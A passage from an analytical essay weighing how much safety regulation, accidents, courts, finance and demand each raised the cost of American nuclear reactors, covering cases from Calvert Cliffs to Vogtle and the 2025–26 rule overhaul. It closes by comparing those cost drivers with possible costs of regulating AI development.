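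The AP1000 partly supports this. According to the thesis, Westinghouse thought its concrete shield building could already withstand the impact of a commercial aircraft, but the NRC asked the company to reassess it, which left Westinghouse little choice but to add steel. When the MIT team modelled ways to make future containments cheaper, the amount of reinforcing steel was the most influential variable, and also one of those that safety standards constrain most. But Westinghouse also wanted a plant that was simpler to build and operate, and its patents and papers list those aims alongside safety, so only part of the redesign should count as a cost of regulation.

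So the true share for the containment could be well above 30 percent. It could also be lower, since the team had no direct measurement of how much inspectors slowed the work. That makes IFP's "at least" too strong even for this one building.

### The same plant at two prices

The 1988 edition of the database also made two cost estimates for a 1,144-megawatt pressurized water reactor entering service in 1987. Based on the median American experience, the plant had an overnight cost of $2.53 billion and took 98 months to build. Based on a small group of the cheapest projects, it had an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and took 72 months. The typical project cost 74 percent more than the well-run one, under the same regulator.

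Forsyth and colleagues built a model of this gap, which comes to $1.31 billion once they add interest at 4 percent. In the model, rework caused 48 percent of the gap and slow work on the site 30 percent. Interest and late equipment account for the rest. They then divided the blame among the parties to the project:

| Who caused the extra cost | Share |
|---|---|
| Design and management team | 40.6% |
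| Construction subcontractors | 26.1% |
| Regulator | 22.2% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11.2% |

The regulator's 22 percent is mostly an assumption, so its rough agreement with the MIT figure is weak confirmation. Forsyth and colleagues chose values for how skilled the designers and subcontractors were, calculated how much rework their mistakes would cause, and put the remaining rework down to unfinished designs. They attributed all of that remainder to the NRC because the agency often ordered design changes in those years. But a utility that started building before its drawings were finished would have had some of the same rework without any new rule. The results also depend heavily on the inputs. If the subcontractors are assumed to be only moderately skilled, their share rises from 26 to 38 percent.

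Forsyth and colleagues call the model a stylized exercise and designed it to study contracts rather than regulation. Its 22 percent figure also excludes any costs the rules added to the cheaper plant, which had to comply with them too.

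## Accidents, courts, finance and demand in particular cases

Engineering accounts can show that crews did a lot of rework without showing why. Histories of single plants help because they record who decided what, and when. They can show that something drove up costs at one plant, but not how common it was, and people mostly remember the plants that went worst. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, put a Washington State reactor on the cover of its report on nuclear power. The owners had stopped work on the reactor at 60 percent complete, after spending $2.1 billion. The office also reminded readers that other plants were producing reliable, cheap electricity.

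### Calvert Cliffs and environmental review

From January 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act required every federal agency to weigh the environmental effects of its decisions. The AEC applied the act narrowly because it feared long delays. Its staff were already struggling. Between 1965 and 1970 the staff had grown by about 50 percent and their caseload by about 600 percent, according to the NRC's history. Even before any environmental lawsuit, the average review of a construction permit had lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months.

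Environmentalists sued over the AEC's new rules, using the Calvert Cliffs plant, then under construction in Maryland, as their example. They objected to four provisions:

- Licensing boards ignored environmental issues unless somebody raised them.
- Nobody could raise issues other than radiation at hearings announced before March 4, 1971.
- Boards had to accept other agencies' word that a plant met their environmental standards.
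- A plant that already had a construction permit would get no environmental review until it applied to operate.

On July 23, 1971, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the AEC in *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission*. The court held that the agency itself must weigh environmental costs against benefits at every important stage, whether or not anyone objected, and that delay and expense did not excuse it from doing so. But the court did not require a particular outcome, so the AEC could still approve a damaging plant if it had honestly considered the damage.

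The fourth provision affected cost the most because it left any design changes until the plant was nearly finished. The court suggested that the AEC consider pausing construction during its reviews, but the agency mostly didn't pause it. According to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, a magazine article from the time, the AEC partly suspended work in a few cases, largely over transmission lines, and let construction at Calvert Cliffs continue because stopping would have been so expensive.

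Pielke repeats an estimate that the decision affected 88 reactors then in permitting, construction or licensing. Resources counted 97, about a third of them under construction. Both figures count reactors that needed a new review, far more than the number whose owners had to rebuild anything.

In a later article, Pielke overstates the ruling's effect by claiming that it halted all nuclear licensing for 18 months. The AEC issued eight construction permits and six full-power operating licences in 1972, up from four and two in 1971, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. Pielke also estimates that each extra year of review before construction adds about $700 million to a $10 billion project, at 7 percent interest, but this charges interest on the whole $10 billion before the utility has borrowed most of it. A year's delay costs that much only when the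 plant is nearly finished, as some were in 1971.

The ruling made licensing more laborious but did not deter utilities, which ordered 38 reactors in 1972 and 42 in 1973, more than in any earlier year.

### The Browns Ferry fire

In March 1975 a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to insulation while using a lighted candle to look for air leaks near electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven and a half hours. According to the NRC's *Before the Browns Ferry Fire* (2013), it disabled all of Unit 1's emergency cooling systems and many of Unit 2's. The operators had to improvise to prevent damage to the reactor. Crews used water hoses after portable carbon dioxide extinguishers failed to put out the fire.

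Reactors rely on backups, and the fire showed how one event could disable several of them. Suppose two cooling systems each have a 1-in-100 chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that a fire will destroy the cables to both, the risk of losing both is about 11 times as high. Adding a third system with cables in the same place would reduce the risk of losing all cooling only slightly.

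The NRC therefore told every plant to keep the cables of redundant safety systems at least 20 feet apart or to protect them with barriers and fire-fighting equipment, according to Nuclear Engineering International. In a finished plant, this can mean rerouting cables through concrete walls. A commenter on Pielke's article, who claimed to have been the NRC's project manager for the Shoreham plant, recalled that the fire requirements "hit very hard".

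The rule addressed a real weakness, although it looks like a ratchet because one accident led to strict requirements for every plant. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready* reports that inspectors had criticized the cabling at Browns Ferry about a year before the fire, and that nobody had corrected it. Better enforcement of the existing standards might have prevented the fire and avoided some of the later expense. The NRC eventually relaxed its approach in July 2004, 24 years after it formalized the detailed requirements, by approving an alternative that lets operators concentrate on the components that matter most to safety.

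### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island's second reactor, in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically and a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure, as it should have. The valve then stuck open, but control room instruments indicated that it was closed. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, no instrument showed whether water covered the core. The operators thought the system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

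The Three Mile Island accident began with a small fault that the operators made worse, whereas regulators had expected a serious loss of cooling water to begin with a large broken pipe. Similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants, but nobody had passed on the information. The NRC responded with stricter operator training, control room reviews, more safety equipment, at least two resident inspectors at each site, and new emergency plans.

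The NRC stopped issuing operating licences. In February 1980 it began allowing plants to load fuel and start low-power tests again, and that August it issued the first new full-power licence, to North Anna 2 in Virginia. Meanwhile, the owner of a completed plant waiting for a licence had to keep paying interest without selling any electricity. Plants still under construction had to meet new equipment requirements, and the new rule on evacuation plans applied to them as well as to plants already running.

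Glenn Williams, who worked for two firms that designed reactors in this period, told the American Nuclear Society that owners paid for rework three times, once for the original work, once to remove it and once to install the replacement. Crews did the rework out of sequence and often in cramped conditions. This helps explain how the median cost of plants under construction during the accident could be 2.8 times that of earlier plants, although other problems also contributed to the difference.

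Before the accident, regulators may have caused only a small part of the rework. The American Nuclear Society describes a study from the early 1970s in which about 12 percent of change notices during construction came from regulatory requirements. Others came from poor coordination or from work that failed inspection. The study counted notices rather than their cost, and one new safety requirement might cost more than a hundred small corrections. It also came before most of that decade's new rules.

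Three Mile Island is the clearest American case of an accident leading to new demands on half-built plants. But the regulator, the NRC, still let reactors run. In the nine years after it licensed North Anna 2, it gave full-power licences to more than 40 others, many with little opposition.

### Shoreham

The Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) spent 22 years and more than $5 billion on the 809-megawatt Shoreham plant in New York, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #74*. The plant cost over $6,000 per kilowatt and never operated commercially.

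After Three Mile Island, the NRC required each utility to plan how to evacuate everyone within ten miles of its plant. The agency assumed state and local governments would help, but it couldn't force them to. At Shoreham, on Long Island, both the county and the state refused. Governor Mario Cuomo said evacuating Long Island after a major accident would be impossible. The plant's supporters replied that nobody would need to evacuate the whole island.

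In 1988 the NRC changed its rule so that it would judge an emergency plan written by the utility alone and assume that governments would do their best in a real emergency. Shoreham received a full-power licence in April 1989, six weeks after LILCO agreed to hand the plant to a state agency for one dollar. The former project manager who commented on Pielke's article recalled that Shoreham never ran above 5 percent power and reached that level for only two days.

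Some of Shoreham's problems came from equipment failures rather than opponents. A nuclear plant needs emergency diesel generators to power its cooling systems if the grid fails. On August 12, 1983, the crankshaft of one of Shoreham's three generators broke during a test. Within two weeks, inspectors found cracks in the crankshafts of the other two, according to the NRC's *Issue 91*. Four of the 24 connecting-rod bearings were also cracked. Transamerica Delaval made all three generators.

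The former project manager wrote that the manufacturer had ignored quality-assurance requirements, and that LILCO had to construct a new building for three generators from another company. According to the engineering website Accendo Reliability, the plant took two years to regain permission for low-power tests. Without strict testing, LILCO might not have discovered the fault until a blackout.

New York's utility regulator also penalized LILCO $1.4 billion for defective construction and mismanagement, the largest such penalty it had imposed, according to Westfair Online. That is roughly a quarter of what the company spent. The regulator may have judged LILCO harshly because it belonged to a state government that opposed the plant, but the broken crankshaft was a real defect.

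The refusal to plan for emergencies made Shoreham worthless to its owner, but it explains much less of the plant's high construction cost. LILCO had received the plant's construction permit in 1973, years before the emergency-planning rule existed. The Seabrook plant in New Hampshire faced a similar refusal from Massachusetts, whose border lay within ten miles. New Hampshire supported the plant, however, and the NRC licensed it in 1990 under the 1988 rule. Seabrook had cost over $6 billion, or more than $5,200 per kilowatt. Both plants were extreme cases, and their different outcomes suggest that local opposition threatened a reactor most when the host state joined it.

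### When utilities stopped buying

The accident at Three Mile Island is a popular explanation for the end of American reactor orders, but the dates do not fit. These figures come from the Energy Information Administration:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
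| 1978 | 2 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

US utilities ordered 129 reactors from 1971 to 1974 and only 13 in the next four years. Of the 124 cancellations up to 2003, 53 came before 1979. The Three Mile Island accident in 1979 may have stopped orders from recovering and hastened later cancellations, but it cannot have caused the collapse in orders in 1975.

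Regulation could still have contributed, since the rules were already multiplying in the early 1970s. But other explanations also fit the timing.

#### Reactors sold at a loss

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million, or about $128 per kilowatt. The company expected to lose money but hoped to attract other buyers. Westinghouse soon made similar offers. The NRC's history puts the two companies' losses in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while *A Nuclear Renaissance?* in The New Atlantis puts them at more than $1 billion.

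The strategy brought in orders but misled customers. Utilities took the fixed prices as a guide to what reactors cost, then signed contracts that required them to pay the actual costs. If a plant costs $200 million to build and the manufacturer sells it for $130 million, but the next buyer pays the full $200 million, the price rises by 54 percent even though the construction cost has not changed.

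Manufacturers were also selling reactors much larger than the ones they had run, which produced 200 megawatts or less. Before Oyster Creek opened in 1969, the AEC had issued permits for 38 larger reactors, 28 of them between 800 and 1,100 megawatts, according to the NRC. Builders could not learn from one generation of plants before starting the next.

Artificially low early prices explain part of the apparent increase in cost and why many buyers were disappointed, but not why costs kept rising among reactors that utilities started after manufacturers stopped offering fixed prices. More fixed-price contracts would not necessarily have helped. Williams worked on a later project where contractors used every design change to demand more money, until the owners paid hundreds of millions of dollars to buy out the contracts.

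#### Slower demand and expensive money

By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, with 45 percent of all the nuclear capacity they had ever ordered. They had spent about $10 billion on them. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) collected the reasons they gave. Many reactors had more than one:

| Reason given | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | about 50 |
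| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
| Other sources of electricity had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused permission | 6 |

Utilities never gave regulation as their only reason for cancelling a plant, but they gave difficulty raising money as the only reason for five cancellations. Regulation may still have mattered at least as much as finance, because if a new rule adds $500 million to a plant's cost and the owner can't borrow it, the owner may report a financial problem. The Energy Information Administration similarly thought that regulation alone was not enough to justify a cancellation, but that rules could make a plant unaffordable by raising its cost and delaying its opening.

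Utilities had to order reactors many years before they would need the electricity, so they relied on forecasts of demand. When forecasts fell, a utility could save money by cancelling a reactor without putting its customers' supply at risk. But a plant designed to replace expensive oil could still be worth finishing even if demand was lower than expected.

High interest rates made construction delays more expensive. With interest, a $5 billion plant built over ten years would cost about $7.5 billion at 8 percent and about $9.3 billion at 12 percent. Private utilities were especially exposed because by then they raised more than half of their new capital from outside investors, compared with 30 percent in the early 1960s. High interest rates explain cancellations better than they explain the rise in overnight cost.

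Coal plants faced the same slow demand and high interest rates, yet between 1972 and 1982 utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants, totalling about 23,000 megawatts, compared with nearly 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. Reactors were easier to give up because they took longer and cost more to build, and their final cost was harder to predict. Regulation contributed to all three problems, so the rules and the poor market made each other's effects worse.

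#### Cheap gas

Cheap natural gas cannot explain the collapse of the 1970s, when many in the industry expected gas to run out. It better explains what happened after 2008. The blogger transhumanist_atom_understander (2026) notes in *Nuclear may have had bigger problems than over-regulation* that the NRC licensed 14 new reactors during the later revival, but companies built only two. The blogger suspects that the 2008 financial crisis did more damage than gas because electricity demand stopped growing, leaving utilities little reason to build anything large.

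Utilities that did need new capacity had a much cheaper option. According to Pielke, gas plants cost an average of $722 per kilowatt to build in 2022 and could be running within two or three years of the decision to build. The 12 unbuilt reactors show that permission alone was not enough to get a plant built, but regulation may still have done harm, because it also affected the price at which utilities turned the reactors down.

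### Vogtle 3 and 4

The two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia cost about $35 billion, even though the project should have avoided many of the problems of the 1970s. Its builders used the AP1000, a standard design that the NRC had newly approved, and had a combined licence before they began full construction.

Regulators can approve a reactor design without a complete set of construction drawings. When the NRC planned its newer licensing process, it asked for an "essentially complete design" but let the amount of detail vary with each part's importance to safety. At Vogtle, construction began before the engineering was complete, so specifications kept changing while crews worked.

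Pielke, drawing on a US Department of Energy report, writes that 40 to 80 percent of components failed their tests at various points in construction. Suppliers had not made nuclear-grade parts for years, and they delivered prefabricated modules late or incomplete. About 30,000 workers had no experience building a nuclear plant, because the long gap in American nuclear construction had left few people with any.

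Quality-assurance rules made these mistakes more expensive, as they had at Diablo Canyon. Pielke cites a 2010 study by NRC staff estimating that such rules add 15 to 25 percent to construction costs, compared with an approach that focuses on the greatest risks. If that held for Vogtle, eliminating the added cost would reduce its overnight cost from about $10,800 per kilowatt to between $8,600 and $9,400. The saving might have been larger at a project with so many failed tests, but the reactors would still have been very expensive.

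Vogtle is therefore good evidence that a standard design and an early licence don't guarantee a cheap plant. It is weaker evidence about what an AP1000 must cost, because the cost of the first project after a long gap also includes training workers and suppliers. Unit 4 went more smoothly than Unit 3 and cost less, and Pielke expects a series of ten identical reactors to bring much larger savings. That is plausible, but one pair of reactors can't show how large the savings would be. Unit 3 bore much of the one-time cost of finishing the design and preparing the workforce, so Unit 4 could have been cheaper even if the crews had stopped improving once work on it began.

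## What nuclear safety spending bought

Safety rules that made reactors more expensive were a bad bargain only if the added safety was worth less than it cost. It is fairly easy to measure how much safer everyday operation at American plants became after 1979, but very hard to measure how much the risk of a meltdown fell.

### How plants ran after Three Mile Island

The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the Three Mile Island accident faulted the NRC for concentrating on licensing rather than safety. The agency then paid more attention to how utilities ran their plants. It issued eight times as many fines in 1987 as in 1978, according to *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026). The utilities also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979 to inspect one another's plants and share news of malfunctions.

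In 1980 the average American reactor produced about 56 percent of the electricity it could have produced at full power all year, according to the Energy Information Administration. Since the early 2000s the figure has been around 90 percent. Not all of this improvement came from regulation. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulating electricity markets and consolidating ownership raised reactors' output by about 10 percent, mostly through shorter outages.

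Workers also received much less radiation. Their collective dose fell from roughly 800 person-rem per reactor in 1980 to below 100 by the 2010s, according to NRC records. At the agency's current estimate of 5.8 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, a fall of 700 person-rem prevents about 0.4 deaths per reactor each year, or 40 a year across a hundred reactors. If avoiding one person-rem is worth $5,200, that reduction would justify spending about $3.6 million a year on each reactor. However, some of the exposure in 1980 came from installing equipment that the NRC had ordered after the accident.

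### Estimating the risk of a meltdown

Core-damage frequency is the estimated chance per year that a reactor's fuel will overheat and melt or break apart. Engineers usually calculate it by listing the events that could start an accident, multiplying the frequency of each by the chance that all the systems meant to stop it fail, and adding the results. If a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, and all its backup cooling then fails one time in 5,000, that sequence adds 1 in 100,000 per year to the total.

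The first full study of this kind, the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975, put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that it relied on uncertain data about equipment and left out several causes of accidents, such as earthquakes and ageing parts. By the time of the Three Mile Island accident, American reactors had run for only about 500 reactor-years. If the estimate had been right, the chance of a meltdown that early would have been about 1 in 40.

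In 1982 researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a different method, based on *accident precursors*, which are real malfunctions that could have led to core damage. They estimated how likely each one had been to do so, added up the probabilities and divided by the total years of reactor operation. For example, if 500 reactor-years included one meltdown and ten events that each had a 1-in-100 chance of becoming one, the estimate would be 1.1 in 500, or about 1 in 450 per reactor per year. For 1969 to 1979, they estimated a risk of between 1 in 600 and 1 in 220. A few events, chiefly Three Mile Island and the Browns Ferry fire, accounted for most of it. The industry's new institute argued that the true risk was many times lower.

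By the mid-2000s, the industry's own risk assessments put the average chance of core damage at around 1 in 50,000 per reactor per year, several times lower than in the early 1990s. Part of that fall came from better models rather than safer plants. Serious near misses also became rare. The NRC counts an event as significant if it had at least a 1-in-1,000 chance of leading to core damage, and it found none in the two decades after 2002. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through nearly the whole thickness of the reactor vessel's steel lid. The NRC had let the owner postpone the inspection that found the hole. Risk models are weakest on problems like this one, which nobody had thought to include.

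The accident record is too short to confirm the low modern estimates of meltdown risk. If each reactor's yearly chance of a meltdown is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* reactor-years is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. American plants have run for about 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown, so we can be fairly confident that the average risk was below 1 in 1,500 per reactor-year, but not that it was much lower. Confirming a risk of 1 in 50,000 would take 150,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 1,500 years with a hundred reactors. Worldwide, five large power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years, or 1 in 4,000, although a single tsunami caused three of those meltdowns.

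If the Oak Ridge figures had been right and safety had not improved, the United States should have had between 7 and 20 more meltdowns. Either plants became much safer or they were already safer than Oak Ridge estimated.

### Whether the added safety was worth its cost

Whether the spending paid off depends largely on the yearly risk of a meltdown before it, which is uncertain. Suppose safety measures cut that risk to 1 in 50,000, and a meltdown does $200 billion of damage, close to Japan's official 2016 estimate for Fukushima.

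| Yearly risk before the measures | Damage avoided per reactor per year | If only one meltdown in ten is that bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | $6 million | $0.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $196 million | $20 million |
| 1 in 600 | $329 million | $33 million |

If the measures added $2 billion to the cost of a reactor, financing that at 8 percent would cost $160 million a year. If every meltdown were as bad as Fukushima, the spending would pay off as long as the reactor's original risk of a meltdown was above about 1 in 1,200 a year, which is well below Oak Ridge's estimates. If only one in ten were that bad, the measures would avoid about $90 million of damage a year even at Oak Ridge's highest estimate, so they would cost more than they saved. The one-in-ten assumption is probably closer to the truth for American plants, because at Three Mile Island the containment held and the cleanup cost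 about $1 billion.

Much of the improvement also came from cheaper measures at plants already running, such as better training, clearer instruments and shared reports of malfunctions. These measures are easy to justify even at the low estimates, much more so than tearing out and replacing finished work.

Bernard Cohen, the physicist who described regulatory ratcheting, estimated that nuclear safety spending cost $2.5 billion per life saved. He divided about $2 billion of added cost per plant by the 0.8 deaths that the Reactor Safety Study implied over a plant's lifetime. He attributed the whole cost increase to safety, used a risk estimate from before Three Mile Island and left out property damage. The same calculation with Oak Ridge's meltdown rates gives roughly $30 million to $75 million per life saved, still several times the NRC's value of $9 million per life.

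Other safety rules vary just as widely in their cost per year of life saved. In 1995, Tammy Tengs and colleagues compared about 500 life-saving measures and found that the median cost was $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxins, a group that included radiation. Spending too much to prevent exposure to feared substances was therefore not unique to the NRC.

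### Deaths from burning coal instead

A safety rule can also cause deaths if it leads a utility to burn coal instead of building a reactor. Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that coal in Europe caused about 24.5 deaths from air pollution per terawatt-hour of electricity. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 7.9 terawatt-hours a year, and generating that much from coal would kill about 190 people. Even if the reactor had a 1-in-1,500 chance each year of an accident that killed 10,000 people, its expected toll would be about seven deaths a year.

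Some direct evidence of this effect comes from 1985, when the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two nuclear plants over safety problems. Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal plants replaced nearly all the lost power, and that babies born afterwards in the most polluted places weighed about 5 percent less.

The number of deaths to blame on nuclear regulation is much less clear. Many cancelled reactors were planned for demand that never appeared, so utilities didn't burn coal in their place. Coal has also become cleaner. Lucas Henneman and colleagues estimated in 2023 that American coal plants caused about 43,000 deaths a year in the early 2000s but 1,600 in 2020, after many had closed or installed scrubbers. Blocking a reactor in 1975 therefore probably did far more harm than blocking one does today.

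### The dispute over low doses

Estimates of deaths from radiation depend partly on the *linear no-threshold* model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, down to zero. If a million people each receive one millirem, their combined dose is 1,000 person-rem, and the model predicts about 0.6 deaths. If doses that small are harmless, the actual number would be zero.

The question is hard to settle by counting cancers. Pappas (2026) explains in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that at doses below a few hundred millirems, cancers caused by radiation are difficult to distinguish from other cancers. David Brenner and colleagues showed in 2003 that if 500 people are enough to measure the effect of 100 rem, measuring the effect of 10 rem takes about 50,000 people, and 1 rem takes 5 million.

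Supporters of the model cite a 2006 review by the US National Academies, which found it the best fit to the available evidence, and a 2023 study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States. In that study, workers who had accumulated 10 rem died of solid cancers at a roughly 5 percent higher rate. The researchers couldn't fully account for smoking and other habits, but the link persisted when they looked only at low doses.

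Critics reply that cells repair damaged DNA, so a dose spread over years should do less harm than the same dose received at once, as at Hiroshima. They also point to Kerala in India, where a study of about 70,000 people living on naturally radioactive sand found no excess cancer. A study of that size could easily miss a small effect, so the result is weak evidence for a threshold. In 2021 the NRC rejected petitions to abandon the model.

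The worker study makes it risky to assume that low doses are harmless. But a regulator can accept the linear model and still refuse to spend $1 million to avert one person-rem, because the benefit is small even under that model.

### Loosening the rules since 2025

American regulators had tried to loosen their approach before. In a 1994 consultants' survey, 41 percent of plant employees reported that the NRC had retaliated against their plants for refusing its requests. In 2000 the agency adopted an inspection system that focuses on the greatest risks.

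The current attempt goes much further. On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to propose a wholesale revision of its rules within nine months and finish it within 18, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. It also set deadlines of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and 12 months for decisions on extending existing licences. The order argued that the NRC had guarded against remote dangers while ignoring the harm done by other sources of energy. It called the linear no-threshold model flawed and told the agency to reconsider it and ALARA.

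In March 2026, NRC officials said they would meet the November 23 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). But by September the chairman, Ho Nieh, expected work on the rules to continue "well into next year", according to Murphy's *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026). The planned dates below come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

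| Change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licensing framework for any type of reactor, which Congress required in 2019 | Final since March 2026 |
| Use of safety data from military and Energy Department reactors | Finalized in October 2026 |
| Deadlines for contested hearings | Final rule published in November 2026 |
| Narrower role for the independent safety committee | Direct final rule announced in November 2026 |
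| Radiation protection, including ALARA | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Overhaul of reactor licensing | Proposed; final rule planned for February 2027 |
| Licensing of very small reactors | Proposed; final rule planned for January 2027 |

The hearing rule is meant to shorten the stage at which opponents present evidence, from at least nine months to about four (Gayed, 2026, *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*).

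Removing old rules in bulk proved harder than speeding up procedures. In December 2025 the NRC announced a "sunset rule" that would make certain regulations expire within five years, according to ANS's *NRC updates* (2026). By early January the NRC had withdrawn part of the rule.

The proposal on ALARA would leave the legal dose limits unchanged. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026) describes ALARA's replacement as a "graded approach", in which operators must take stricter precautions as workers' doses get closer to the limit. The Energy Department has already dropped ALARA. Nieh said the change would remove ambiguity and help designers of small reactors most, and didn't expect it to change much at existing plants. If so, it won't save existing plants much money, which fits the evidence that ALARA in the strict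 sense was never the main cause of high costs.

How much ending ALARA could reduce safety depends on how operators respond. By the NRC's figures, a worker who received the legal limit of 5 rem a year for 20 years would have nearly a 6 percent chance of dying of cancer as a result. At 0.1 rem a year, closer to what reactor workers typically receive now, the chance is about 0.1 percent. Few workers are likely to approach the limit, but without ALARA operators would have less reason to keep doses so far below it.

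Britain's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, published its final report in November 2025, with 47 recommendations. It called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear plants and proposed a single commission to replace overlapping regulators. It also wanted clearer limits on the duty to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", so that operators would not spend heavily on tiny risks. Its examples included the roughly £700 million that the builders of Hinkley Point C in Somerset were spending to protect fish, a cost unrelated to radiation. The government accepted the recommendations in principle the same month.

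### The case against speed

Guerra and Khlaaf object that nobody has a tested replacement for ALARA or the linear no-threshold model. They argue that the public might accept some risk in return for clean electricity, but see no such justification for a reactor that only powers one company's data centres. AI companies are investing in the firms that will supply their reactors, which Guerra and Khlaaf think could weaken those firms' attention to safety. They are also alarmed by plans to draft licensing documents with language models, because engineers come to understand the plant by writing the safety argument themselves.

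Others worry about the NRC's independence. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, said that Trump's orders had compromised it, partly by requiring the agency to submit rules to the White House. Nieh replied that the NRC still made its own decisions. White House review can also slow reform. By September 2026, a final NRC rule on credit ratings had been waiting there for 358 days, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026).

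The independent safety committee's record shows that outside advice can be valuable. In 1956 the committee found too little information to conclude that Fermi 1, a novel reactor planned near Detroit, could operate safely. The AEC approved construction anyway, and two of the reactor's fuel assemblies later melted, though no radiation escaped. Under the NRC's new rule, the committee still reviews novel designs. Longstreth and colleagues, who warn against overcorrecting, had recommended relieving it of routine work. They are more concerned that sweeping changes will disrupt the agency and reduce public trust in it just as applications arrive.

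### Early results

Licensing has become faster. The NRC (2025) reported finishing its review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months, nine months early and 11 percent under budget. The NRC took 14 months to approve construction of a small reactor at Clinch River in Tennessee, about as long as the average construction licence took in 1966. It renewed the licences of the Hatch plant in Georgia in less than a year, compared with an earlier average of about two and a half years, according to Nuclear News' *Hatch SLR approved by NRC in under 12 months*.

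The executive order can't be the only reason. The NRC accepted TerraPower's application a year before Trump signed it, and Congress had ordered reforms in 2019 and 2024. Repetition also helped. The agency used 60 percent fewer resources to review a second test reactor from the company Kairos, which was very similar to its first.

There is little sign yet of cheaper plants. In November 2026 the NRC approved construction of four small reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, but Dow has not decided to build them, and they will need a separate licence to operate (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026). Faster approval saves little interest. If a company has spent $200 million before construction starts, a nine-month delay at 8 percent interest costs about $12 million, a tiny part of a multibillion-dollar project. Larger savings would have to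 come from fewer changes during construction, and none of the newly approved plants is far enough along to show them.

The effect on safety will take longest to appear. In the 18 months after the order, 94 reactors accumulated about 140 reactor-years. Even if none of them had a meltdown, that would show only that the yearly risk per reactor was below about 1 in 47. Precursors and inspection findings will give earlier warning, provided inspectors keep looking for them. At one uranium conversion plant, the NRC has already cut planned inspection hours by 40 percent.

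## Which causes of nuclear cost could act on AI

Safety rules raised the cost of American reactors most when they coincided with other problems, such as unfinished designs, expensive loans and inexperienced crews. AI developers have only some of these problems. Nobody has measured most of the effects below, so the last column is a judgement.

| Cause of high nuclear costs | AI counterpart | Likely strength |
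|---|---|---|
| Rules that change in mid-project | A new requirement during training or just after release | Strong if the developer must retrain the model, weak if a software patch is enough |
| Many different designs | Each new model is partly a new design, and each government may want different tests | Moderate |
| Labour on site | None for the model, though data centres need construction crews | Weak |
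| Financing during delay | Lost sales, plus payments for computing the developer has already reserved | Strong |
| Court challenges | Lawsuits over a licence to train or release a model, or over a data centre's permits | Strong only if the law requires permission in advance |
| Cheap substitutes | Older models, foreign models and models that anyone can download | Strong |
| Skills lost when building stops | Researchers who leave during a long ban | Weak while new models appear every few months |

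### Trained once, copied cheaply, soon replaced

Utilities built each reactor on site over years, and every site needed its own walls, cables and inspectors. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) explains that a developer does the main training once per generation of model and after that mostly pays to run it. Another copy of the model costs almost nothing. Making a model therefore has no real equivalent to the slow work under inspection that raised costs at one reactor after another.

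Data centres are more like reactors. According to *The finances of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, a one-gigawatt data centre needs about $38 billion up front, more than twice what Vogtle 3 and 4 cost per gigawatt. But factory-made servers account for 60 percent of its total cost of ownership. A rule about how a model must behave also doesn't require changes to the building.

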